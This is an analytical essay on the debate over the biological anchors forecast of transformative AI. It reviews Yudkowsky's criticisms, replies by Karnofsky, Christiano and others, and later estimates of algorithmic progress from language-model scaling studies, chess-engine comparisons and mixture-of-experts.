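Karnofsky didn't mind having his organisation's report compared with Moravec's book. He thought Moravec's forecast was impressive for its time. Taking the forecast date as 2010–2020 for the sake of argument, he compared it with the majority view in 1988 that human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. If transformative AI came in about 2060, as he expected, Moravec would have been much closer to the truth than the majority. Yudkowsky seemed to expect AGI between 2025 and 2040, so the forecast should look even better to him.

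Karnofsky could have strengthened this argument by using the date in *Mind Children*, 2028, instead of 2010. If AGI comes in 2030, a forecast of 2010 is 20 years too early, but a forecast of 2028 is only two years too early. Moravec's forecast would then be 18 years closer than the 2020 report's median of 2050, although he made it 32 years earlier. If AGI comes in 2045, his forecast is off by 17 years and the report's median by five.

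Moravec was also closer to the truth than many AI researchers about how much computing power they needed. His adviser, John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were already powerful enough and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs. When Moravec began saying in the 1970s that researchers needed about a million times more computing power, colleagues found the estimate horribly pessimistic. Shulman thought Moravec's methods were looking "pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". AI's abilities were years behind Moravec's schedule, and the price of computing had fallen more slowly than he and Kurzweil expected. But in 2021 AI was booming, using roughly as much computation as Moravec had said it would need.

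Christiano, who said he had only skimmed the essay, asked what Yudkowsky was comparing the method with. He argued that to show a forecasting method doesn't work, a critic should point to another that has done better. He thought forecasts like the biological anchors had done fairly well compared with the alternatives, and he found Moravec's view more reasonable than the one Yudkowsky held ten years later. Oliver Habryka replied that good forecasters often can't spell out their full method, and that people can learn from a criticism without being offered a replacement. Christiano agreed with this but still thought the claim that the method "never works" needed evidence about how often it had worked.

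### How much past failure should count

Yudkowsky has Eliezer say that earlier failures may justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism" about a new model, and that people should judge a new argument on its merits. Yudkowsky thought Moravec's failure counted against the 2020 report because the report contained nearly the same mistake.

Yudkowsky's examples give little support even for tentative scepticism. Moravec's forty-year forecast doesn't expire until 2028. The Kurzweil forecast in the essay is about the price of a computer, and the unnamed forecaster gave no date. The clearest failed forecast is Yudkowsky's own, from 1999.

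Forecasts of AGI are also hard to score before AGI exists, because a forecast can fail as soon as its date passes but can't succeed until AGI arrives. Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2035, and that an excellent method produces forecasts spread evenly over the years from 2015 to 2055. By the end of 2026, more than a quarter of them will have failed and none will have come true, so people could say that this method had never worked either. A run of failures is therefore weak evidence against a method unless the dates were much too early or its users kept postponing them. Moravec did postpone his, which is better evidence for Yudkowsky than the failure of the 2010 date.

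The forecasts that have already expired were too early, so a person who learned only from them would move the report's 2050 estimate later, but Yudkowsky thought 2050 was already too late. In his dialogue, the character OpenPhil raises a version of this objection, suggesting that if engineers can be expected to find more efficient routes than biology did, the character Eliezer should have told Moravec to expect AGI before 2010. Eliezer gives the objection some weight and admits that he reasoned that way as a teenager, when he had a T-shirt spray-painted "Singularity 2005". He now thinks that Moravec's number was irrelevant to when AGI would arrive, and that the right response in 1988 was "I don't know".

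Humbali thinks that a person who doesn't know should move towards the published forecast, since it is wide and modest. Yudkowsky replies that a wide distribution can still imply a very confident claim. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away is far more spread out than Open Philanthropy's, but it implies only about a 1% chance of AGI in the next thousand years. Being unsure of one's own view is no reason to move towards 2050 in particular, without an independent reason to trust the method that produced that date.

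Five years later, the 2020 report's date looks wrong. Astral Codex Ten puts it about twenty years too late, whereas the failed forecasts Yudkowsky had listed were too early. Most of the error came from the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, the parameter Yudkowsky had joked about, and little came from the quantities taken from biology.

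## December 2021: whether a brain-based estimate can bound the date of AGI

Yudkowsky's case against biological forecasts did not depend only on their record. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argued that the date of AGI depends on three quantities, and that forecasters can graph only one of them:

- The computing power people can get, which has grown steadily for decades.
- What people know about building minds. This grows too, but nobody has a good way to measure it.
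- The computing power AGI would take at each level of knowledge. He thought people knew almost nothing about this.

AGI becomes possible once people can get as much computing power as they need to build it at their current level of knowledge. The available amount keeps rising and the required amount keeps falling, so the first should eventually reach the second. But people can graph only the available amount, so they can't tell from the graph when that will happen.

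Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a joke, Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the law is true, destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200, and the smartest people have an IQ of 190, they will be able to do it in 15 years. But if somebody made up the 200, the date is useless, however reliable the trend. Estimating the 200 in other ways and combining the results wouldn't help if none of the methods measured the right thing. He thought Open Philanthropy had made this mistake with its anchors.

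Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress allows for growing knowledge, but Yudkowsky thought it assumed that future researchers would follow the same approach faster. He expected them to find a different approach that used computing power differently.

He also thought a mind could need far less computation than the brain uses. Even at full speed, a typical neuron fires only about 200 times a second, so whatever a brain does in a moment of perception can take only about 100 steps in sequence, with billions of neurons working in parallel. A fast processor can do parallel work one step at a time, but slow parts working in parallel can't always do a long sequence of steps faster. Some tasks that take a brain an enormous number of operations might therefore take a chip far fewer, if its builders knew how. This argument suggests that AGI could eventually need less computation than a brain, but it doesn't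 help predict when anyone will know enough to build it that way.

The dialogue's Moravec replies that evolution is blind, so engineers with as much computation as evolution needed shouldn't find the rest very hard. Eliezer answers that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thought that predicting when AGI will arrive from the brain's computation was the same mistake as predicting it from the brain's power consumption. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the method proves too much because it would work equally well for any resource. People see the mistake with power because they know that neurons pump ions and chips switch transistors. He said they miss it with computation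 because they don't know how brains use computation or how the first AGI will. If they knew, he thought, they would find those uses just as different.

Karnofsky replied on 23 December with a list of conditions under which he would be interested in a forecast based on power. Scott Alexander reproduced it in his 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten:

- People could measure the power that does useful computing, leaving out gross waste.
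- AI systems generally got better as they used more of it.
- Their usage was just coming within a few powers of ten of the brain's.
- They were just starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution.
- They had seemed roughly insect-like at about an insect's level of power.
- Nobody had a clearly better measure with similar properties.

Karnofsky thought computation was the better measure, since extra power would mainly be used for more computing. He also thought scientists were more likely to match the brain's efficient use of computation, which is a matter of software, than its efficient use of electricity.

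The list is a good answer to the charge that the method would work for any resource, because it gives reasons to prefer one resource to another. The comparison with insects is its weakest item. Cotra had judged DeepMind's StarCraft program to be about as impressive as a honeybee, which does a similar amount of computation, but Alexander wondered what standard she was using to compare them. The list doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky. If AI improves with more computation, that is a reason to track computation, but not a reason to expect human-level AI at roughly the amount the brain uses.

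### Forecasting from inputs

Shulman gave a broader defence in the top-voted comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He said AI progress comes from computing power, research effort and time. Computing power had grown by many powers of ten and research effort by only a few, so he argued that forecasters should model computing power most carefully.

He thought this could constrain the date even without a precise estimate of what AGI needs. Companies were increasing their computing power so fast that in the next decade or so they would cover much of the distance between the amounts used for 2021's models and amounts that looked like overkill. He therefore thought forecasters should put extra probability on that decade, and less on each later year if chips stopped improving.

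Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that a constant amount of research still produces better algorithms every year. She asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu answered that every algorithm has a range in which more computing power helps, beyond which returns fall steeply. He argued that new algorithms mainly extend this range, so most of the progress still comes from the extra computing power they can use.

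Christiano used chess to compare progress in hardware and software. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the winner's computing to far less than a thousandth of the original. By that measure hardware mattered more, but software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, which the old programs could not have met with any realistic amount of hardware.

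Kosoy then pointed out that Xu's model could give Cotra's only limited support. If researchers quickly find good algorithms for whatever computing power they have, they should match biology by the time they have as much computing power as biology used, so a biological figure would be an upper bound on the amount needed. But Cotra put 65% of her weight on brain-sized neural networks trained with modern methods, and those methods might reach their limits before matching biology. The next methods might then need a completely different amount of computing power.

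Alexander's review uses a story to show what can go wrong. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, and decides that ships will do so too once they are as big as the Moon. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is about 200 metres long. The scientist thinks the Moon is 350,000 metres across (a tenth of its true size) and that ships double in length every 18 years. Ships would have to double in length nearly 11 times to reach that size, so the scientist predicts spaceships in 2052, the same year as the report's median.

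Alexander thought computing power was a better guide than ship length because people can use it in place of knowledge. With enough of it, they could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, or re-run evolution until it produced something intelligent. On this view, a new insight reduces the computing power needed for something already possible, and Cotra's model covers such reductions. Alexander's Victorian replies that people could always stand a very long ship on its end and climb into space. This is a fair objection, because a route can be possible in principle and still require too many resources to indicate when a practical one will appear.

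In the end Alexander said he did "not make an update of literally zero" on the report. Shulman's argument had influenced him, along with a table by Christiano in which nature usually outperforms human engineers by a few powers of ten. But the report's date was close to what he already believed, so he had little to change.

### Bounding and pinpointing

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had attacked the report for an assumption it doesn't make, that developers will take one particular expensive route to transformative AI. The report calculates when that route will become affordable. If the route would work, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by then, either that way or more cheaply.

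Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had already said that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI in the way the model imagines. He expected narrow AI products to attract money and data and gradually become broader, with no single enormous training run at the end. He contrasted the report with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. The report leaves out influences that people can already identify and that will almost certainly matter. He used it, together with informal reasoning, to decide which probabilities were hard to defend:

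| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

The report estimated that by 2060 a project could afford some of the largest training runs anyone might need, on models ten times the size of a human brain. Researchers would also have had forty years to improve their algorithms and collect data, about as long as from the Apple IIe to 2021. Karnofsky said he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. On most subjects he would have called that a 60–65% probability, but here he lowered it to 50% because he thought there was a burden of proof.

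Some passages in Cotra's report support his reading. She wrote that her probabilities should be underestimates if her analysis of the expensive route was right, because other routes might be ready sooner. She expected the model's probabilities to be too low for dates such as 2075, by which time researchers would probably have found an entirely different route. But she expected them to be too high for dates such as 2025, because data, testing or regulation could hold a project back even if it had enough computing power. She thought these and other distortions might roughly cancel out, and concluded that the result was most reasonably read as "a rough central estimate".

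So the report's reasoning bounds the date, but the report presents the result as a central estimate. Yudkowsky could fairly criticise it as a central estimate because Cotra had called it one. Karnofsky was right that showing that AGI is unlikely to come by the expensive route doesn't refute the bound.

A brain-based estimate can bound the date of AGI only if the expensive route works and computing power is the only obstacle. Cotra left 10% of her probability outside all of her anchors, which Epoch AI notes allows for some failure here. A reader of Karnofsky's reply thought data was the larger problem. Language models could learn from a huge supply of text, but nobody knew what data or practice environments would teach an AI everything a transformative model needs. Another reader answered that a company spending $10 billion on computing could, for a tenth as much, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000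 a year for five years to create the data. Karnofsky found the data objection stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He still expected developers to solve the problem over several decades, because they would focus on data once computing power was plentiful.

Readers also disagreed about whether evolution's total computation was relevant if nobody would ever use that much. One reader showed that it could matter as a ceiling on the computation AGI needs. Suppose that AGI needs more computation than anyone has used so far, and that someone spreads their probability evenly over the powers of ten up to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 40 powers of ten away, each power gets 2.5%. If it is 20 away, each gets 5%, which doubles the probability that AGI needs only slightly more computation than people have already used. Yudkowsky's point about knowledge is a reason to doubt the assumption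 of an even spread.

### Too late without being a bound

The OpenPhil character in the dialogue objects that Eliezer calls the 2050 forecast predictably too late but also denies that it is even a soft upper bound, and asks him to choose between the two claims. If the report's route to AGI would work, 2050 is a soft upper bound, and a better method would probably bring AGI sooner. If the route wouldn't work, or if people's ignorance makes AGI require even more computation than the report supposes, 2050 could be too early.

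Eliezer admits that "there's some justice to that" and separates his two claims. The first is that the biological estimate, on its own terms, provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. The second is that his own model of AI, which has nothing to do with the estimate, implies an earlier date.

These claims are consistent, because Yudkowsky could have separate reasons for thinking the estimate too late while also thinking it uninformative. But the concession weakens the essay as an argument for short timelines. If the estimate is uninformative, rejecting it gives nobody a reason to expect AGI sooner. That reason has to come from Yudkowsky's own model, which he had deliberately not turned into a probability distribution.

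Yudkowsky did offer one argument to people who insisted on biological anchors. In 1960, he suggested, someone with unlimited computing power and no idea how minds work might have had to re-run evolution, which would take about 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent had since reduced the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude. More knowledge would keep bringing it closer to the computation of a single brain, so an estimate based on the methods of 2020 would probably be too high. Yudkowsky called this "nothing but a clever argument" for people whose errors he couldn't all correct. To illustrate how far he thought progress could go, he imagined a textbook from the future that explained how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

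Alexander noted that new methods could also increase the computation needed. Deep learning needs more than Moravec had imagined, and its successor might need even more. Deep learning might also be unable to produce AGI, leaving people to wait decades or centuries for the right idea. He called this "a pretty strong response", but added that Yudkowsky still expected new methods to speed AI up on balance.

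### What if you're wrong?

Humbali also has a mathematical argument for moving towards Open Philanthropy's forecast. Eliezer puts more probability on each year before 2050 than Open Philanthropy does, so his distribution is more concentrated, which means it has lower *entropy*. Humbali says that doubt should make the distribution less concentrated, which would move its median later.

But a distribution can spread out without its median moving. Suppose that in 2021 someone thinks AGI is equally likely in each of the next 20 years. That is 5% a year, and the median is the end of 2031. She then decides that there is a 30% chance her reasoning is wrong, and that in that case AGI is as likely to come in the first five years as after 2041. The probability that it comes by the end of 2031 is now:

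0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 50%

She is less certain than before, but her median is the same.

She could instead adopt a forecast that gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in each of the next 100 years. Like the 50,000-year forecast, it is wide but confident, because it makes her 80% sure that AGI won't arrive within 20 years.

Doubt should move the median only if there is a reason to expect errors in one direction. Yudkowsky had moved his own dates slightly later because events had tended to take longer than he guessed. Karnofsky's adjustment for the burden of proof also moved probability to later dates, but he described his reasons as generic and didn't point to a similar record of errors.

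### Whether the GPT design would saturate

Yudkowsky challenged the bound most directly by doubting that scaling existing methods to brain size would produce AGI. He suspected that if the exact GPT design were scaled up to the size Cotra had calculated for a brain and trained with 2021 methods, its error in predicting text would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that the model would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better".

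Cotra's brain-sized network has about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Training it on tasks of medium length would take roughly 11 powers of ten more computation than GPT-3 used. Even Shulman trusted the scaling laws for the next two powers of ten but not for the next ten. It was therefore reasonable to doubt that the design would keep improving all the way, though much bolder to guess that it would stop so soon.

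Karnofsky didn't think the exact GPT design would produce transformative AI either. But he thought something not too far from it was a strong contender, especially if researchers had decades to improve it and build better training environments. His bound therefore relied on some invention as well as scale.

The guess is hard to score, partly because GPT-4 didn't exist yet and the name could have meant almost any successor to GPT-3. Developers also changed the design and training of their models as they made them bigger, so the released models don't test the exact 2021 design.

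The evidence on scale counts against an early ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective reports that the scaling laws have mostly held and credits much of the improvement since 2020 to giant data centres. It also reports that the computation available for training grew about 3.6-fold a year. Over six years that is about 2,000-fold, or a little over three powers of ten, so it provides little evidence about the other eight.

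Around 2024, developers began training models to reason at length before answering and making much more use of *test-time compute*, the computation a model does while working on an answer. The length of the tasks that AI could complete then began to grow faster. These gains support Karnofsky's looser claim about designs not too far from GPT. They are not evidence that the GPT design of 2021 would have kept improving on its own, because they depended on new training and a new way of using computation.

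Alexander thinks the paradigm shift Yudkowsky had predicted hasn't happened yet, and he doesn't count test-time compute as one. But Yudkowsky had also said that a modest advance within deep learning would ruin the report's calculation if it cut costs by more than half in two years, and algorithms did improve faster than that. Alexander also credits him with expecting AI before 2050 whether deep learning produced results quickly, as it has so far, or someone found a better method.

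Karnofsky's reading of the report as an upper bound has aged better than Cotra's reading of it as a "rough central estimate", because an early arrival of AGI wouldn't refute an upper bound. But Karnofsky also said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. By 2026, according to Alexander, most estimates of AGI's arrival ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Davidson's successor to the biological anchors model gave 2030 when John Crox put newer data into it.

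## Better algorithms as a moving target for compute forecasts

Cotra estimated how much compute a transformative model would need with 2020 methods, and for most of her anchors she assumed that better methods would halve this requirement every two to three years. Later studies of language models found a halving time of about eight months. Some of that research also suggests that there is no single rate, because the amount of compute a new method saves can depend on how much a developer has.

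### Measuring an algorithm in compute

Researchers compare two training methods by the compute each needs to reach the same performance. If an old method takes 3×10²⁰ FLOP and a new one takes 10²⁰, the new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of three. A developer can use the new method to train an equally good model with less compute, or a better model with the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines *effective compute* as physical compute multiplied by this gain. A 10²⁵ FLOP training run with methods 100 times as efficient as those of 2020 therefore counts as 10²⁷ FLOP in Cotra's units, and forecasters can compare it directly with her anchors.

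Researchers can measure the gain from better algorithms by training old and new models to the same standard and counting the operations each requires. They can also collect published results for many models and attribute to algorithms whatever improvement the extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this second method to the way economists estimate productivity, as the output growth that input growth doesn't explain. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore distorts the estimate for algorithms.

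### The source of the two-to-three-year figure

Cotra's main source was an experiment of the first kind, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

She had two supporting sources. Hernandez and Brown also looked at mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem. Between 1996 and 2017, the time the best commercial software took to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months. The older survey that Christiano summarised for her was by Katja Grace. It covered fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, and found that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware had. Grace advised readers to treat these figures as optimistic, because people tend to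 notice problems on which progress is fast, and progress is probably faster on problems with good measures.

Cotra assumed slower progress partly because these tasks were narrow and partly because she thought that halving the compute needed to train a transformative model might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Halving every two years is a 1.4-fold gain each year, and halving every three years is a 1.3-fold gain.

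Astral Codex Ten now puts the actual rate at 3.0-fold a year. Cotra's estimate would still have been much too low if she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, because her adjustment accounts for less than a third of the difference between 1.3 and 3.0 on a logarithmic scale.

Part of the trouble was the choice of AlexNet's performance as the target. By 2019 it was easy to match, and researchers had already found the obvious savings. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of progress differed by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. The choice of method also matters. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 statistical study of image recognition found a halving time of nine months.

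### Yudkowsky's backtests

If better algorithms reduce the compute for a fixed task at a steady rate, they should have done so in the past as well. Yudkowsky used this to test the assumption in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He thought it implied the following:

| Result to reproduce | Methods allowed | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019 | Those from before the transformer | About 2× |
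| AlphaGo's professional-level Go | Those of 2006 | 8 to 16× |
| Any deep-learning result of 2021 | Those of 2006 | About 50× |

The figures come from counting halvings in the compute required. GPT-2 appeared two years after the transformer, which allows one halving at Cotra's faster rate. The 15 years from 2006 to 2021 allow between five and seven and a half halvings, or a reduction by a factor of roughly 30 to 180. Yudkowsky's 50 is near the lower end of that range.

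He thought these implications were absurd. In 2006, making a neural network wider didn't help much, and networks with many layers didn't work. A researcher with 50 times as much compute would have had no good way to use it.

Later measurements support Yudkowsky on GPT-2. Before the transformer, many language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design that reads text one piece at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at 2017 compute levels, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as a modern transformer to do equally well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the transformer's compute gain at about 7 times, with a range from 3 to 46. Even the bottom of that range is above Yudkowsky's factor of two.

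This is a narrow test, because he chose a two-year window that contains the transformer, the biggest improvement of the decade. An average rate that holds over thirty years can be badly wrong over two. The 2006 examples are harder to excuse this way, because they cover a longer period and the question there is whether the old methods could have produced the result at all.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* doesn't address the backtests, but it does argue that people shouldn't confidently expect a new paradigm to dominate by 2040, even if AGI has arrived by then. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and Karnofsky suspected that AI had changed direction more often before 2012 because it was making less progress. One commenter thought Yudkowsky's best point was that the report should have modelled improvements in *how performance scales*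 with compute. On this view, forecasting AGI by scaling up GPT-3 was as unwise as scaling up the methods of 2005.

### What chess showed

Christiano gave the most concrete reply by comparing two chess programs, Fritz, the champion of 1995, and Stockfish 8, from about two decades later. He avoided newer versions of Stockfish that contain neural networks, because he wanted to isolate the compute a program uses while playing.

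He found that better software reduced the compute needed to match 1995 performance by a factor of 50, while hardware improved by a factor of far more than 1,000. Over 20 years, a 50-fold saving means the compute needed halved every three and a half years, which is even slower than Cotra assumed. But the same software progress saved far more at the 2015 level of performance, because the old programs would have needed an impractically large increase in compute to reach it.

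Christiano was using tests by Hippke, a LessWrong writer who ran a further comparison in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, so the compute needed for a given playing strength halved about every 19 months. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over the same period. Giving the old version eight times the compute closed 30% to 50% of the gap in playing strength, depending on which ratings Hippke used. An attempt to test a 1990s program the same way failed because Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which left the size of the gap unknown.

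In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke had also estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 processor, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997.

Shulman thought much software progress consists of adapting to new hardware, since new algorithms don't work well on old machines. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, replied that the modern chess engine Stockfish beats old programs on equal hardware unless the machine is too old to have enough memory for it. Steiner also thought better software might reduce the hardware needed for AGI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that this progress might be less predictable than progress in hardware.

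Mark Xu's idea that more compute helps each algorithm only within a limited range fits the chess results well. Within the older program's range, the newer one seems to need modestly less compute for the same performance, but beyond that range the difference can't be expressed as a saving in compute. Xu still thought forecasters could convert the compute of any later year into 2020 compute, at a rate that improves smoothly. Vanessa Kosoy asked what this could mean if 2020 methods stop improving with more compute before they reach AGI, since no reasonable amount of 2020 compute would then be equivalent.

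Kokotajlo answered that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough to build transformative AI with 2020 methods, and said that Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. If he was right, the exchange rate exists, but nobody can check it by running the experiment.

### The estimates for language models

Ho and colleagues applied the statistical method to language models. They began with a scaling law, which relates a model's error in predicting text (L) to its number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D):

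L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The other letters are constants. The formula then multiplies the parameter count N by e^(at) and the amount of data D by e^(bt), where t is the number of years since a base date, so each parameter and each piece of data counts for more as the years pass. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so algorithms make effective compute grow at a rate of a + b. Effective compute therefore doubles, and the compute requirement halves, every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years.

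They fitted variants of this formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using three standard collections of text. The preferred variant gave a halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it contributed more than algorithms did.

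Ho and colleagues doubted their own figure of 22,000, because no pair of models in their data showed a gain that large. The effects of new methods and larger training runs are also hard to separate, since both arrived over the same period, and their approach can't distinguish better algorithms from better data. They warned that some recent innovations might bring little benefit in small models, so the result doesn't show that a tiny modern model could match a much larger old one.

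*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving time with two similar estimates of the same kind of progress. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, which corresponds to a halving time of six months, and a study of open models found about threefold, which corresponds to seven and a half months.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher number. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute required fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes *post-training*, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely believed to have used enormous compute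 to make up for inefficient methods, so the next models to match them appeared to be a large advance in efficiency. The post does measure how quickly others can catch up with an inefficient leader, but Cotra needed to know how quickly the best available methods improve.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual inventions behind the factor of 22,000. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate savings, including the one from the switch from the LSTM, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. Adding other papers' estimates for things they hadn't tested, such as better data, still left the total below 100.

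They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and the gap between the two designs grew as compute increased. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2023 gave these savings:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers.
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting too much extra compute into larger models and too little into more data, and DeepMind's *Chinchilla* paper corrected this in 2022.
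- 2.6-fold from improvements that save about the same proportion at any scale.

Together these come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. That is within a factor of seven of the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of either curve becomes a large error at the scale of 2023 models. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and a well-tuned LSTM might do better.

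Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* had reported a similar contrast. Three improvements that work at any scale reduced the compute needed by about 3.5-fold in total, while methods that depend on scale had reduced it by 10- to 50-fold or more. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the experiments had tested only one scale-dependent method, with unclear results, and that transformers are a huge improvement even in very small models. The LSTM experiments support both views, since the transformer was well ahead at the smallest scale and further ahead at larger ones.

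If a gain grows with compute, a single invention can look like years of steady progress. Suppose developers invent nothing after the modern transformer but keep increasing their compute about fourfold each year. By Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, the developers' models would still increase their advantage over an LSTM by 63% a year, so a 100-fold advantage would become 266-fold in two years. A comparison with an earlier transformer, whose disadvantage is the same at every scale, would show no progress over those years.

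Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These results use figures somewhat different from those in the paper's current version. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute comes from the switch to transformers.

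These are the yearly gains that the different comparisons produce:

| Comparison | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for most anchors | 1.3 to 1.4× |
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 (*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*) | 1.7× |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8× |
| Known inventions against an LSTM, with growing compute (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1× |
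| Similar inventions with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP (Forethought) | 1.9× |
| Catching up with earlier leaders, 2023–2025 (MIRI) | 16 to 60× |

The evidence doesn't support a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress. About threefold a year is a fair summary for the leading language models while their developers were rapidly adding compute, which is the situation Cotra was forecasting. It would be a poor guide to progress if compute stopped growing, or to what a small laboratory can do. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that export controls on chips could slow algorithmic progress that needs more compute but would do much less to slow progress that doesn't.

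The usual formula multiplies compute by a separate factor for algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls it misspecified, because most past gains have favoured large training runs. The paper considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough compute to take advantage of them.

### From 22 years to 12

Astral Codex Ten describes the distance that Cotra's model had to cover as twelve powers of ten. GPT-3 had used about 10²³ FLOP, so this leads to about 10³⁵, a little above the median for her medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time needed is 12 ÷ log₁₀ g:

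- At 3.6-fold a year, 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years, which leads from 2020 to about 2042.
- At 10.7-fold a year, 12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 years, which leads to about 2032.

Both rates come from Astral Codex Ten's account of John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. The slower one, 3.6-fold, is the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected. The faster one uses Epoch AI's data and combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with a 3.0-fold gain from algorithms. The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence.

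The lower rate is a simplification of Cotra's forecast. After 2025, her trends for spending, hardware and algorithms combine to give only 2.6-fold growth a year for this anchor. She expected spending to grow much faster before 2025, which raises the average.

Most of the ten years' difference comes from algorithms. Raising the algorithmic factor in the slower rate from 1.3 to 3.0 gives growth of about 8.3-fold a year and cuts the time needed to 13 years. Correcting only the growth in physical compute would give about 18 years.

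But Cotra had also limited how much compute better algorithms could ever save, to a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach that limit in 2026. The requirement would then stay at 3×10³¹ FLOP, which a project could first afford in 2044 on her trends for spending and hardware, the same year as with her original rate. Without the limit, threefold progress brings the date forward to about 2033. For this anchor, then, the limit distorted the forecast as much as the assumed rate did, and correcting only one of them would not have been enough.

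The 12-year figure also treats compute and algorithms as independent. If much of the threefold gain depends on training runs continuing to grow, a slowdown in chip production or investment would reduce both factors.

### Mixture-of-experts

Yudkowsky gave *mixture-of-experts* as an example of how methods might change. A mixture-of-experts network contains many smaller parts, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so it can have far more parameters without needing more compute per word. He said that if the technique matured, engineers might train "slices of brains" on fewer examples instead of training an entire brain-sized network.

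He didn't expect this to happen. He said that if he had thought the technique was promising, he wouldn't have drawn attention to it, because he didn't want to shorten timelines.

Mixture-of-experts did turn out to be useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek improved it, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* lists those improvements among the techniques that made DeepSeek's models cheap to train. DeepSeek's R1 then matched OpenAI's o1, presumably at a fraction of the development cost.

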